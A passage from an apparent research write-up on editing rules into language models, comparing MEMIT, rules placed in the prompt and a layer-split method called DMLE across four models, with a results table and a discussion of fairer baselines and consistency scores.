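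The DMLE method therefore makes one change to the early layers for the formula and description, and another to the middle layers for the instance. MEMIT, an extension of ROME, changes several neighbouring layers. The table shows the percentage of numerical instances to which each model correctly applied the altered rule.

| Model | MEMIT | Rule in the prompt | DMLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 23.1 | 30.9 | 59.2 |
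| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.5 | 52.8 | 63.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 39.9 | 50.6 | 64.6 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 26.6 | 38.6 | 41.2 |

Here, editing the weights worked better than putting the rule in the prompt, the reverse of what Lampinen and colleagues found with fine-tuning. But the comparison favours DMLE, which received the formula, the description and a worked instance together. The other methods edited each form separately, and the table gives their average.

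A fairer comparison is with a version of DMLE that also used all three forms but put every change in the same layers. On Qwen2-7B, this version scored 50.6% on instances, so using different layers for different forms added 14 points. On a measure of whether the three forms agreed, MEMIT scored 19.6%, the same-layer version 82.5% and DMLE 87.6%. Most of the improvement in consistency therefore came from giving the editor all three forms, including an example of the rule in use.
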